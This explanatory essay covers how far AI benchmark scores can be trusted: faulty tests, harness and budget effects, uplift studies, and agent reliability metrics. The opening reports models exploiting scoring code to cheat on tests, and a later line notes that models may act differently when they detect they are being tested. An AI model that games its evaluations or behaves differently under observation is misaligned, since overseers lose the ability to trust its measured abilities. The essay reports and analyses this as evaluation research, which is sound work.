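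Models that nobody built to cheat also do it. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, found in 2025 that on some tasks where OpenAI's o3 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet could see the scoring code, the model exploited it in every attempt. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in July 2026 that every model it had tested for cheating had tried to cheat, according to Notes from the Circus' *The Automated Understudy*. The same essay reports that METR estimates GPT-5.6 Sol can complete tasks about 11 hours long if cheating counts as failure, and over 270 hours long if it counts as success.

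Testers should keep a record of successful cheating instead of just deleting those runs. A model that breaks into a scoring program has shown that it can find and exploit a weakness in software, which matters to a security team, even though it hasn't shown that it can fix the bug it was given.

### Tests that reject right answers

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified focused on 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of the tasks, mostly tests that rejected working code.

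In 35.5 per cent of the audited tasks, the tests required details that the description never mentioned. One task asked for a tool to use the type hints in a program. The tests tried to import a function called "get_annotation", the name the original programmer had chosen, and crashed if the model had called its function anything else. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for extra features that the description left out. For example, a programmer had fixed three bugs in a mathematics library together. The task description covered only one of them but the tests covered all three, so models often fixed the bug they were asked to fix and still failed.

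The 59.4 per cent figure applies only to the audited tasks, which are harder than the rest. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16 per cent of the full benchmark. If all those tasks were impossible, no model could legitimately score above 84 per cent. The best published score was already 80.9 per cent, so the remaining failures were weak evidence of what models could not do. A model could exceed 84 per cent if it had learned the unstated requirements in training, but its higher score would then partly measure contamination.

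OpenAI estimates that about 30 per cent of SWE-bench Pro's public tasks are broken, so a model that solved every sound task and no others would score about 70 per cent. The best models had reached 80.3 per cent, up from 23.3 eight months earlier. If OpenAI's estimate is right, at least ten points came from broken tasks, perhaps because the tests checked too little, or because the models had memorised the solutions, looked them up or correctly guessed what the tests required. But OpenAI may have counted some usable tasks as broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit, puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15 to 24 per cent.

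Errors in a test's answer key can also make a limit on current models seem firmer than it is. FrontierMath is a set of several hundred difficult, unpublished mathematics problems run by Epoch AI, a research organisation. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported known, uncorrected errors in 2 per cent of the problems, allowed for 10 per cent to be safe, and concluded that another 20 per cent were probably beyond the models of the time. A review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that the finished audit corrected errors in 42 per cent, and that scores went up. Some of the problems that seemed out of reach may therefore have had the wrong answer on file, though not every correction would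 have turned a failure into a success.

### One model, two scores on the same day

Even a sound test can give a low score if the harness handicaps the model. ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple two-dimensional puzzle games without instructions. The player has to discover the controls, rules and goal by trying things, and the score depends on how many actions this takes compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that when the model came out in September 2026, it scored 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another.

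The harnesses differ in what they let the model remember. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's private reasoning (its chain of thought) from one action to the next, and condenses the history when it gets too long.

OpenAI had described this problem in July, after an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did poorly on the same benchmark. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders explain that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after each action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. The model could see its recent moves but not the plan behind them, so it had to work out the game again at every turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed old history instead of deleting it, the score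 on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model produced a sixth as much text.

Memory made more difference to Astra's score than the amount of reasoning did.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in the adapter than with maximum effort in the Standard harness. The best adapter run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

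A model's weights do nothing until some software gives them input, so both scores describe a model and a harness together, and neither is the model's one real score. Someone who wants to know whether Astra can solve such games under any conditions should use 99.9 per cent. The adapter run is good evidence for this because the adapter restores the model's own earlier work and doesn't supply the rules of the games. A company that plans to use Astra should look at the score from the harness that more closely resembles its own.

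The Standard harness has the advantage of testing every developer's model under the same conditions. ARC Prize also believes that a future system with human-level generality should be able to solve the games under those conditions. Epoch AI warns that customising a harness for each model makes comparisons difficult and risks tuning the harness to the test. But the human players could remember what they had been thinking, so the adapter gives the fairer comparison with them. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation says the model effectively reached human parity, because it beat the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. That figure was measured using the adapter. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the players who completed it.

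It is a mistake to compare different models' scores from different harnesses. Astra's 99.9 per cent circulated widely alongside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, and TNW admits that its own coverage made this comparison. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7 per cent. The improvement is still very large, but the published comparison exaggerated it.

### Stopping an agent too early

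Testers usually limit the number of tokens that an agent can use, because long runs are expensive. AISI's *More compute, more capability* tested higher limits. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software engineering tasks by about 25 per cent. Around 8 per cent of AISI's own hacking tasks were solved only with limits of at least 10 million tokens.

A fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first, because the number of tokens an agent needs grows with the time the task would take a skilled person. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to break into one of AISI's simulated networks, and no model did it with fewer than 30 million tokens. If a score is still rising at the limit, AISI treats it as a lower bound on what the model can do.

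Newer models gain more from a larger token budget, so a small one can also hide how fast models are improving. On AISI's hacking tasks, the trend over the past year is about 60 per cent steeper when agents have 50 million tokens per task than when they have 2.5 million. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) likewise finds that fixed budgets can understate newer models' abilities by a growing margin. It recommends reporting scores across a range of budgets and comparing models at the same budgets.

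More computing doesn't always raise a model's score. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model that AISI tested stopped improving within its usual computing budget. The gains are largest where an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program to see whether it crashes. Repeated attempts are also useful only if someone can tell which ones succeeded. If a model solves a task one time in five, and the attempts are independent, there is an 89 per cent chance that at least one of ten will succeed. That is enough for a hacker, who can see when a break-in has worked, but not for a patient, who can't tell which of ten diagnoses is right.

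A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested, so tests can be a poor guide to its behaviour in use.

### Settings, providers and chance

The choice of prompt and settings can also raise or lower a score. In *Why benchmarking is hard*, Epoch AI tested one model with different prompts and settings on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard multiple-choice science questions. The model's average score ranged from 74 to 80 per cent.

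To tell whether such a spread reflects a real difference, testers need to know how much scores vary by chance. If a model gets a share p of n tasks right, and the tasks are a random sample of the kind of task that matters, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For a score of 80 per cent on 50 tasks, this is 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2/50) = 0.11, or 11 percentage points, so the model's success rate on such tasks could plausibly be from 69 to 91 per cent. Halving the margin takes four times as many tasks. On GPQA-Diamond, the margin for a score of 77 per cent is about six points, and Epoch AI found that the spread of scores on that test was not statistically significant.

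Other differences are too large to blame on chance. On SWE-bench Verified, changing only the harness, also called the scaffold, moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. The company that runs the model matters even more. Many companies host copies of the same open model, and according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, a chart from Epoch AI shows that GLM-4.6 scored around 80 per cent on GPQA-Diamond through some of them and below 40 per cent through others.

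Some providers cut answers short or returned nothing, and others refused requests that came too fast. Epoch AI counted those errors as wrong answers in this experiment, which it normally avoids when it publishes scores. The low scores therefore reflect the providers' errors more than GLM-4.6's ability. They still matter to a business that uses one of those providers, since its customers would get the same cut-off answers.

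A margin of error doesn't cover problems like these. Someone who ran thousands of questions through a faulty provider would get a precise estimate of the wrong number. Errors from contamination and bad answer keys also don't go away as the sample grows.

### What a success shows and what a failure doesn't

A success shows that a system can do a task under the conditions of the test, provided testers have ruled out that it reproduced a memorized answer, looked the answer up or exploited the scoring. Failures can result from the budget, the harness or the answer key, so a failure doesn't show that the system can't do the task.

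People who call a system powerful because of a test score should explain how it was achieved, giving the harness, the budget and their checks for contamination. Even then, success under favourable conditions doesn't show that the system will succeed regularly or in a customer's conditions. Astra's score of 99.9 per cent is good evidence that it can learn unfamiliar puzzle games, but a company whose software discards the model's working shouldn't expect similar results.

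The claim that a system is weak is harder to support if it means that the system lacks an ability. One bad result is almost no evidence of that. The evidence is stronger if the model still fails after testers correct the answer key, try several harnesses, and raise the budget until the score stops rising. Even then it isn't proof, since someone may later find a better method.

A sceptic often doesn't need to prove that a system lacks an ability. If a benefit office tests a model with its own software, staff and cases, and the model gets one answer in ten wrong, the office has direct evidence that this arrangement is unreliable. A developer may be right that a better harness would fix the problem, but the office should test that harness before relying on it.

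### Rankings and repairs

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt, who has written a book about benchmarks, considers them fundamentally broken but fixable, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). He defends them by arguing that they can rank models in the right order even when the scores are wrong. In the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, he cites ImageNet, which guided much of the progress in image recognition in the 2010s. Researchers built a deliberately different dataset, ImageNot, from noisy web material and trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch. The designs ranked in the same order as they had on ImageNet, although accuracy scores generally don't carry over from one dataset to another.

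A test with many faults can still rank models correctly, because some faults affect every model alike. Suppose a fifth of the answers in a test's key are wrong, and this lowers each model's score by a fifth. Two models that should score 90 and 70 per cent will get 72 and 56, which are both too low but still in the right order. FrontierMath roughly fits this pattern, since correcting its errors raised scores but left the rankings broadly similar.

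Contamination is more damaging because it can help one model and not another. Hardt accepts that this threatens rankings of language models, whose training data outsiders can't inspect. He recommends giving every model extra training on the same examples before the test, so that none is better prepared. He also warns that rankings based on an average over many tasks can be unstable, because adding a few weak models can change the order of the strongest ones.

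Rankings based on users' votes can be even more fragile. Researchers at MIT and IBM examined Arena, a site where people compare answers from two models and pick the better one. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* reports that removing two of 57,477 votes changed which model came first. Both models that swapped places were versions of GPT-4, so someone who chose the wrong one would probably have lost little. But close scores are now common. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) notes that the top agents on many widely used benchmarks score near the maximum, and that statistical tests often can't distinguish between them.

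Audits can repair tests, and AI has made audits less work. In both Epoch AI's review of FrontierMath and OpenAI's review of SWE-bench Pro, models flagged suspect items before people made the final decisions. A repaired test can still have faults, as SWE-bench Verified did. It was a repaired version of SWE-bench, and three experts had approved each of its tasks.

Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that every leaderboard should publish an audit trail with the results of manual reviews, checks for leaked answers, and a second score on any cleaner part of the test. He points out that OpenAI published the overall findings of its audits but not its verdict on each task, so outsiders can't use the audits to recalculate other models' scores. He also objects to scores companies report on their own undisclosed tests, because nobody else can check them. Keeping the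 questions secret protects a test from contamination, but it also prevents outsiders from finding a faulty answer key unless the company gives an independent auditor access to the questions.

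## Do high test scores carry over to real work?

Auditors can remove faulty questions from a benchmark, but even a sound benchmark usually tests a model on its own. At work, someone has to decide what to ask the model, judge what it produces and do the rest of the job. Researchers can test whether the model helps by comparing people who have it with people who don't.

### How an uplift study works

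In an uplift study, people do realistic tasks, and researchers randomly choose which people can use the AI system or which tasks they can use it on. The uplift is the difference between the average results with and without the system. If 60 per cent of participants succeed with it and 50 per cent succeed without it, the uplift is ten percentage points. Random assignment matters because people otherwise choose when to use AI. A programmer who uses it only on easy tasks will finish those tasks faster than the others even if the AI doesn't help.

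Uplift studies capture effects that benchmarks leave out, such as time spent writing prompts, good advice that the user ignores, and mistakes that the user catches. They also compare what people do with the system to what they would do without it. A model that answers 90 per cent of medical questions correctly adds little for someone who would have found the same answers with a search engine. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the only sure way to measure an application's practical usefulness is to build it and test it with professionals in realistic conditions. They wrote in 2025 that such studies generally found a modest benefit, which came more from assisting professionals than from replacing them.

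Uplift studies go out of date quickly, because recruiting people, running the trial and publishing the results can take longer than developing the next model. Bean, Payne and colleagues collected the data for *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* between August and October 2024, but the paper was published in February 2026, by which time most of the public had moved on to newer models. The main figures in such a study apply to old systems, though its findings about how people use them may hold for longer.

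### Experienced programmers with and without AI

METR's first trial with programmers had a result that almost nobody expected. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. Listing the tasks in advance avoided relying on counts such as lines of code, which AI can raise without any more work getting done.

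Tasks took 19 per cent longer when the programmers could use AI. They had predicted that AI would cut the time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20 per cent. Experts in economics had predicted a saving of 39 per cent, and experts in machine learning 38 per cent. The programmers misjudged the effect of AI even though they were fairly good at telling which tasks would take long (their forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times).

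Screen recordings show that with AI, the programmers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and checking the output. They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code. The slowdown was larger on the tasks they knew best. Their projects averaged more than a million lines of code, and they said the AI did not use unwritten knowledge about the projects.

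The 95 per cent confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2 to 39 per cent, so its size is uncertain. Becker and colleagues warn against applying this result to small new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI might save a lot of time. They also expected more reliable models to change the result.

METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial. Those ten took 18 per cent less time with AI (with a confidence interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more), and the new recruits took 4 per cent less (from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more). Both intervals include zero. METR thinks the true savings are probably larger, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 per cent said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. METR had also cut the pay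 from $150 an hour to $50.

One programmer admitted keeping tasks out of the trial if they would take two hours with AI and twenty without. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks. Nine take two hours each with or without AI, and AI cuts the tenth from twenty hours to two. AI then reduces the total from 38 hours to 20, a saving of 47 per cent. If the programmer leaves out the tenth task, the trial will show no saving. This kind of trial gets harder to run as AI becomes more useful, because fewer people will accept random assignment that might stop them from using it.

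Asking people how much AI helps them is easier but less reliable. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents also estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. At that time, the programmers in the first trial were working more slowly with AI but believed they were working faster. METR's staff, who knew about that trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

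### Code that passes the tests but not the review

In most software projects, a programmer submits a change as a pull request, and someone responsible for the project (a maintainer) decides whether to merge it into the main code. SWE-bench Verified replaces the maintainer with automated tests. To see how much difference this makes, METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects to review 296 changes written by AI, without telling them who or what had written each one.

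After adjusting for how strict they were, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests. When METR gave them human-written changes that the projects had already merged, they accepted only 68 per cent. An AI acceptance rate of 34 per cent would therefore count as 50 per cent of the human level. On this adjusted scale, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower when judged by maintainers than by automated tests.

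Some rejections were for style or for ignoring the project's conventions. Others were more serious because the change broke other code or didn't fix the problem. METR assumed that maintainers would also reject any change that failed the tests, but OpenAI's audit of the benchmark found that working code can fail some of them. METR found such faulty tests on only one of the 27 tasks it checked, and correcting for them made little difference. If they are as common as OpenAI's audit suggests, the gap may be somewhat smaller than 24 points.

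The models had only one attempt, whereas human programmers usually get comments and try again. METR therefore doesn't treat the rejections as a limit on what the models can do, and says better prompting could probably prevent many of them. Still, writing comments for the models would take up maintainers' time. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

### More code than people can review

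*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to reviewers at one software company when nearly everyone used AI. The study followed 802 programmers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to double the number of pull requests they merged. The average number of pull requests per active programmer rose from 21.2 a month to 44.3, a factor of 2.09.

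AI didn't necessarily cause the whole increase. He and his colleagues compared each programmer's output before and after the programmer started using AI, then adjusted for the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. For example, if a programmer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 30 while those coworkers go from 20 to 22, the estimated effect is 1.5/1.1, or 1.36 times as many. Their main estimate is 1.46 times as many pull requests at the level of AI use in April 2026. The gain was about 44 per cent in newer projects but only 12 per cent in older ones, where it could be due to chance. The smaller gain in older projects fits the first METR trial, in which programmers worked on large, mature projects.

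The study did not assign AI use at random, and programmers who adopted AI early were already unusually productive. The estimated gain also depends on the method. Averaged over the whole period after adoption, it is 42 per cent with the basic method, but about 14 and 18 per cent with two methods that compare adopters only with programmers who had not yet adopted AI. Neither of these lower estimates is clearly different from zero. He and colleagues argue that the two methods understate a gain that grows with use. They regard their results as an upper bound for the industry because the company put no limit on spending on AI tools and had many new projects.

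The number of pull requests at the company rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The share that AI reviewed rose from 19 to 84 per cent.

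The company did not have to undo changes more often, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality but weak evidence about slower damage, such as code that nobody understands well enough to repair a year later. Pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20 per cent longer to go from first human review to merging than others of similar size by the same programmer. The number of rounds of review stayed the same at this company, but *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people needed 11.8 per cent more rounds for AI-generated code.

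Pull requests are only a step towards software that people use. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each programmer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the estimated effect of adopting each of three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended.

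| Kind of output | Level after adoption (1 = no change) |
| --- | --- |
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues explain the decline with a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, so extra code is a poor replacement for human effort. If code X and human effort H count equally (assumed here for simplicity), the output of one stage is Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3). With X and H both at 1, output is 1. If AI raises X to 2.8 and H stays at 1, output rises only to 1.24, and even unlimited code couldn't raise it above 1.26.

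The elasticity comes from the same pattern it explains, so it isn't separate evidence that human review is the bottleneck. Programmers may also be putting more into each release. But figures from four app marketplaces show a similar pattern. More new apps have appeared since mid-2025, yet total use of new apps in their first three months has not increased in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet, and Demirer and colleagues can't tell which. Their data also leave out software that companies write for internal use.

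### Patients who consult a model

The medical study by Bean and colleagues shows how much of a model's ability can be lost when people use it. Doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday illnesses, and 1,298 people in the UK imagined being the patient. Each had to choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The study randomly assigned participants to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine or a health website.

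When the models received the full text of a scenario, they named a relevant condition 94.9 per cent of the time on average. People using the same models did so less than 34.5 per cent of the time, which was worse than the control group. The models alone chose the right course of action in 56.3 per cent of cases. People using them did so in less than 44.2 per cent, about the same as the control group.

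Part of the loss happened during the conversation. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66 to 73 per cent of conversations, often because users hadn't told them enough. In 16 of 30 transcripts that Bean and colleagues read closely, the user's first message left out information that the model needed. The models' replies could also change with small differences in wording. Two users described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in similar messages. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

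Users made further errors in choosing among the suggestions, where they did hardly better than chance. The models suggested 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, and about a third of these were correct. Of the conditions in users' final answers, 39 per cent were correct.

Exam questions and simulated patients would not have predicted these failures. The models sometimes scored over 80 per cent on exam questions about conditions where people using them scored below 20. When Bean and colleagues had a language model play the patient, the simulated patients did better than real people, and how often they named the right conditions in each scenario was unrelated to how often real people did.

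Newer models may ask better questions. Real patients know their own symptoms better than someone reading about them, though they may also be frightened or in pain. The result also depends on who the users are. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, those with a language model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5 per cent of the time, compared with 32.4 per cent for those without. Medical students have some idea which details matter and whether a suggestion makes sense, which may be why they could use a model's answers when the public couldn't.

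### Novices in a laboratory

Language models also outperform experts on some written tests of biology, which has led to concern that they could help untrained people do dangerous laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in summer 2025, all of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading language models.

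Four of the 77 people with language models completed the main sequence of tasks (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). With so few successes, the trial can't rule out a sizeable effect. The confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it.

Other measures suggest some benefit. The group with language models had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks and generally got further through the steps. None of the differences in success rate was statistically significant. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in one analysis and estimated that a language model makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 didn't turn most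 novices into competent laboratory workers within eight weeks. It doesn't show what newer models could do, or how much language models would help someone already trained.

### Whole projects and open-ended research

Companies that want to replace workers rather than assist them need to know whether AI can do a whole job. Two benchmarks from autumn 2025 meant to measure this gave very different results. In OpenAI's GDPval, experienced professionals set tasks from 44 occupations, and others in the same occupation compared the AI's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. At launch, they rated the best model's work as good as the expert's or better in just under half of the comparisons. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) used 240 freelance projects, such as animations, architectural plans and small games. The best agent at launch produced work that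 a client would accept on only 2.5 per cent of them.

The scores come from models released within months of each other, so progress in AI can't explain most of the difference. A GDPval task includes instructions and reference files, and typically calls for a document, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. A freelance project in the Remote Labor Index usually takes longer and can involve several kinds of file that have to work together, and a single corrupted video or missing room in a floor plan may make the whole project unacceptable. GDPval is therefore more relevant to an architect who only wants a first draft of a letter, and the Remote Labor Index to a client who plans to use an AI agent instead of hiring an architect. Developers have since replaced the models that produced both launch scores.

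Research is harder to score because part of the job is deciding what would count as a good answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all of the engineering, but the researchers who had worked on the original papers rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar result. Two cases are too few to establish a failure rate, and researchers may judge a rival answer to their own question harshly. But these cases show that an agent can write and run all the code for an experiment and still not produce research that specialists accept.

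### A prediction about forecasting and persuasion

In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interest. They accept that AI far outperforms people at games such as chess. But they reasoned that some tasks have a low ceiling on performance because the outcome depends on things nobody can know or control, and that trained people are already close to that ceiling. Later experiments can test this prediction.

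*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. These results contradict the broader claim that AI can't persuade people better than trained humans can. They also weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning, because if skilled people were already close to the limit of how persuasive anyone can be, AI should not have beaten them by so much.

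Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is narrower, and concerns persuading people to act against their own interest. People lose nothing by changing their minds in a debate. A donation is a closer test because it costs money, but people who give to charity often want to, and don't regard it as acting against their own interest. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raised this objection to an earlier experiment in which people could give up a bonus to charity. A direct test would have to measure whether an AI can persuade people to do something they would regret, such as handing over a password or taking a bad deal. Researchers could do this with small sums in a game and repay any losses afterwards, though the result might not apply to people with their savings at stake.

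Forecasting tournaments avoid the contamination that affects other benchmarks, because nobody knows the answers when the forecasts are due. They usually score a forecast by squaring the difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower scores are better. A forecast of 80 per cent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. On ForecastBench, a running comparison by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters (people with an exceptional forecasting record) were still ahead of every language model in October 2025, though the gap had been shrinking.

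That result agreed with the prediction, but it covers only models from 2025, and many ForecastBench questions are about economic data rather than politics. Narayanan and Kapoor also had in mind trained people, particularly in teams and with simple software, which is a higher bar than one person working alone. To prove them wrong, a model would have to beat such a team at forecasting many political events, by more than luck could explain.

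### Where the gains are lost

A benchmark result is most likely to carry over when the job, like the test, supplies a clear goal, all the relevant information and an easy way to check the answer. Fixing a well-described bug in a new project comes close to meeting these conditions. In the MASAI breast-screening trial, the software also received the same kind of input every time, and radiologists already had a routine for acting on what it flagged. Some of the conditions are missing when a patient with a vague pain has to supply the information without knowing what is relevant, or when a researcher with an open question has to decide what success means.

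Even when the goal and the information are clear, time spent checking the AI's work can cancel the time it saves. Suppose a programming job takes ten hours, with four spent writing code and six spent understanding the problem, testing and reviewing. If AI cuts the writing to one hour, the job takes seven. If someone then needs two extra hours to check code they didn't write, it takes nine, and with four extra hours it takes eleven, longer than before. In all three cases, the writing is four times as fast. The extra hours may also fall on a colleague, so the person using AI can honestly report saving time when the team as a whole has lost it.

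An organisation can skip the checking, as the company that He and colleagues studied partly did. That is reasonable for a disposable prototype. In software that controls payments, a fault that a reviewer would have caught may later cause losses that offset the time saved.

A better model fixes only some of these losses. In the medical study, the models named a relevant condition in 95 per cent of cases when given the full scenario, so better medical knowledge could add at most five percentage points. About sixty points were lost between the model and the user's final answer. To recover them, a model would have to ask about symptoms the patient hasn't mentioned and make clear which of its suggestions matters most. A health service can find where the losses occur by testing a model on complete cases, reading its conversations with real users, and checking what those users decide to do.

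## How reliable are AI agents over repeated attempts?

Suppose an airline tests two customer-service agents on the same 100 requests, five times each, and both get 80 per cent right. The steady agent succeeds on the same 80 requests every time and fails on the other 20. The erratic agent has an 80 per cent chance of success on each request on every attempt, regardless of its earlier results.

Pass@5 is the share of requests that an agent gets right at least once in five attempts, and pass^5 is the share that it gets right all five times. For the steady agent, both are 0.80, because repeating a request never changes the result. The erratic agent has a pass@5 of 1 − 0.2⁵, or 0.9997, and a pass^5 of 0.8⁵, or 0.33. A consistency score can also separate the two agents. It is the average of (2p − 1)² over all requests, where p is the share of attempts at a request that succeeded. A request contributes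 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

| | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average success | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| At least one success in five (pass@5) | 0.80 | 0.9997 |
| Five successes in five (pass^5) | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Consistency | 1 | 0.36 |

Real agents fall between these extremes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on software tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50 per cent chance of success on each attempt at the mixed tasks, GPT-5 would succeed half the time overall and have a pass^5 of 0.34. An agent with a 50 per cent chance on every task would have the same average but a pass^5 of only 0.03.

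### Measuring the gap between capability and reliability

Narayanan and Kapoor described the capability-reliability gap in 2025 and have since tried to measure it with colleagues at Princeton. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) borrows four ideas from industries such as aviation and nuclear power: consistency, robustness, predictability and bounded harm. It measures each on a scale from 0 to 1.

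Their consistency measure includes the (2p − 1)² score, but they also check whether an agent takes the same kinds of action on each attempt, takes them in the same order, and uses similar amounts of time and money. To score resource use, they divide the standard deviation of each resource by its mean, average the results to get v, and compute e^(−v). If cost is the only resource recorded, and it averages $1 per attempt with a standard deviation of 50 cents, this score is 0.61.

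Robustness is accuracy under changed conditions divided by normal accuracy, with a maximum of 1. An agent whose accuracy falls from 80 to 72 per cent when users reword their requests scores 0.9. Rabanser and colleagues also measure robustness when tools fail or data arrives in a different format.

Predictability depends on the agent's estimate of its own chance of success. An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds on about 70 per cent of the tasks where it reports 70 per cent confidence. But an agent that is right 80 per cent of the time and reports 80 per cent confidence on every task is also perfectly calibrated, and its reports don't show which answers to check. Rabanser and colleagues therefore also measure discrimination, the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure. This is the same measure, AUC, that researchers used for the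 sepsis models.

The overall predictability score combines the two. It is 1 minus the average of (c − y)², where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 if the agent was right and 0 if it was wrong. Forecasting tournaments use the same squared error. The agent that always reports 80 per cent confidence scores 0.84. If it instead reported 95 per cent when it was right and 30 per cent when it was wrong, it would score 0.98.

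To score bounded harm, Rabanser and colleagues multiply the share of tasks in which the agent breaks a rule by the average severity of those violations, and subtract the result from 1. They rate severity at 0.25, 0.5 or 1. An agent that commits violations of the highest severity in 1 per cent of tasks scores 0.99, the same as one that commits violations of the lowest severity in 4 per cent. Because an average can hide rare disasters, they leave harm out of the overall reliability score, which is the mean of consistency, robustness and predictability.

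Reliability engineers normally define reliability more strictly, as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues don't claim to estimate that probability. It is hard to estimate for an AI agent because the agent may face requests that nobody listed in advance, and because people often disagree about whether it failed, for example when it reaches the right result by breaking a rule.

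### Fifteen models, five attempts at each task

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026, from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They used two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and combining several steps. In τ-bench, the agent serves simulated airline customers and can change bookings or issue refunds. The team used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the other 24.

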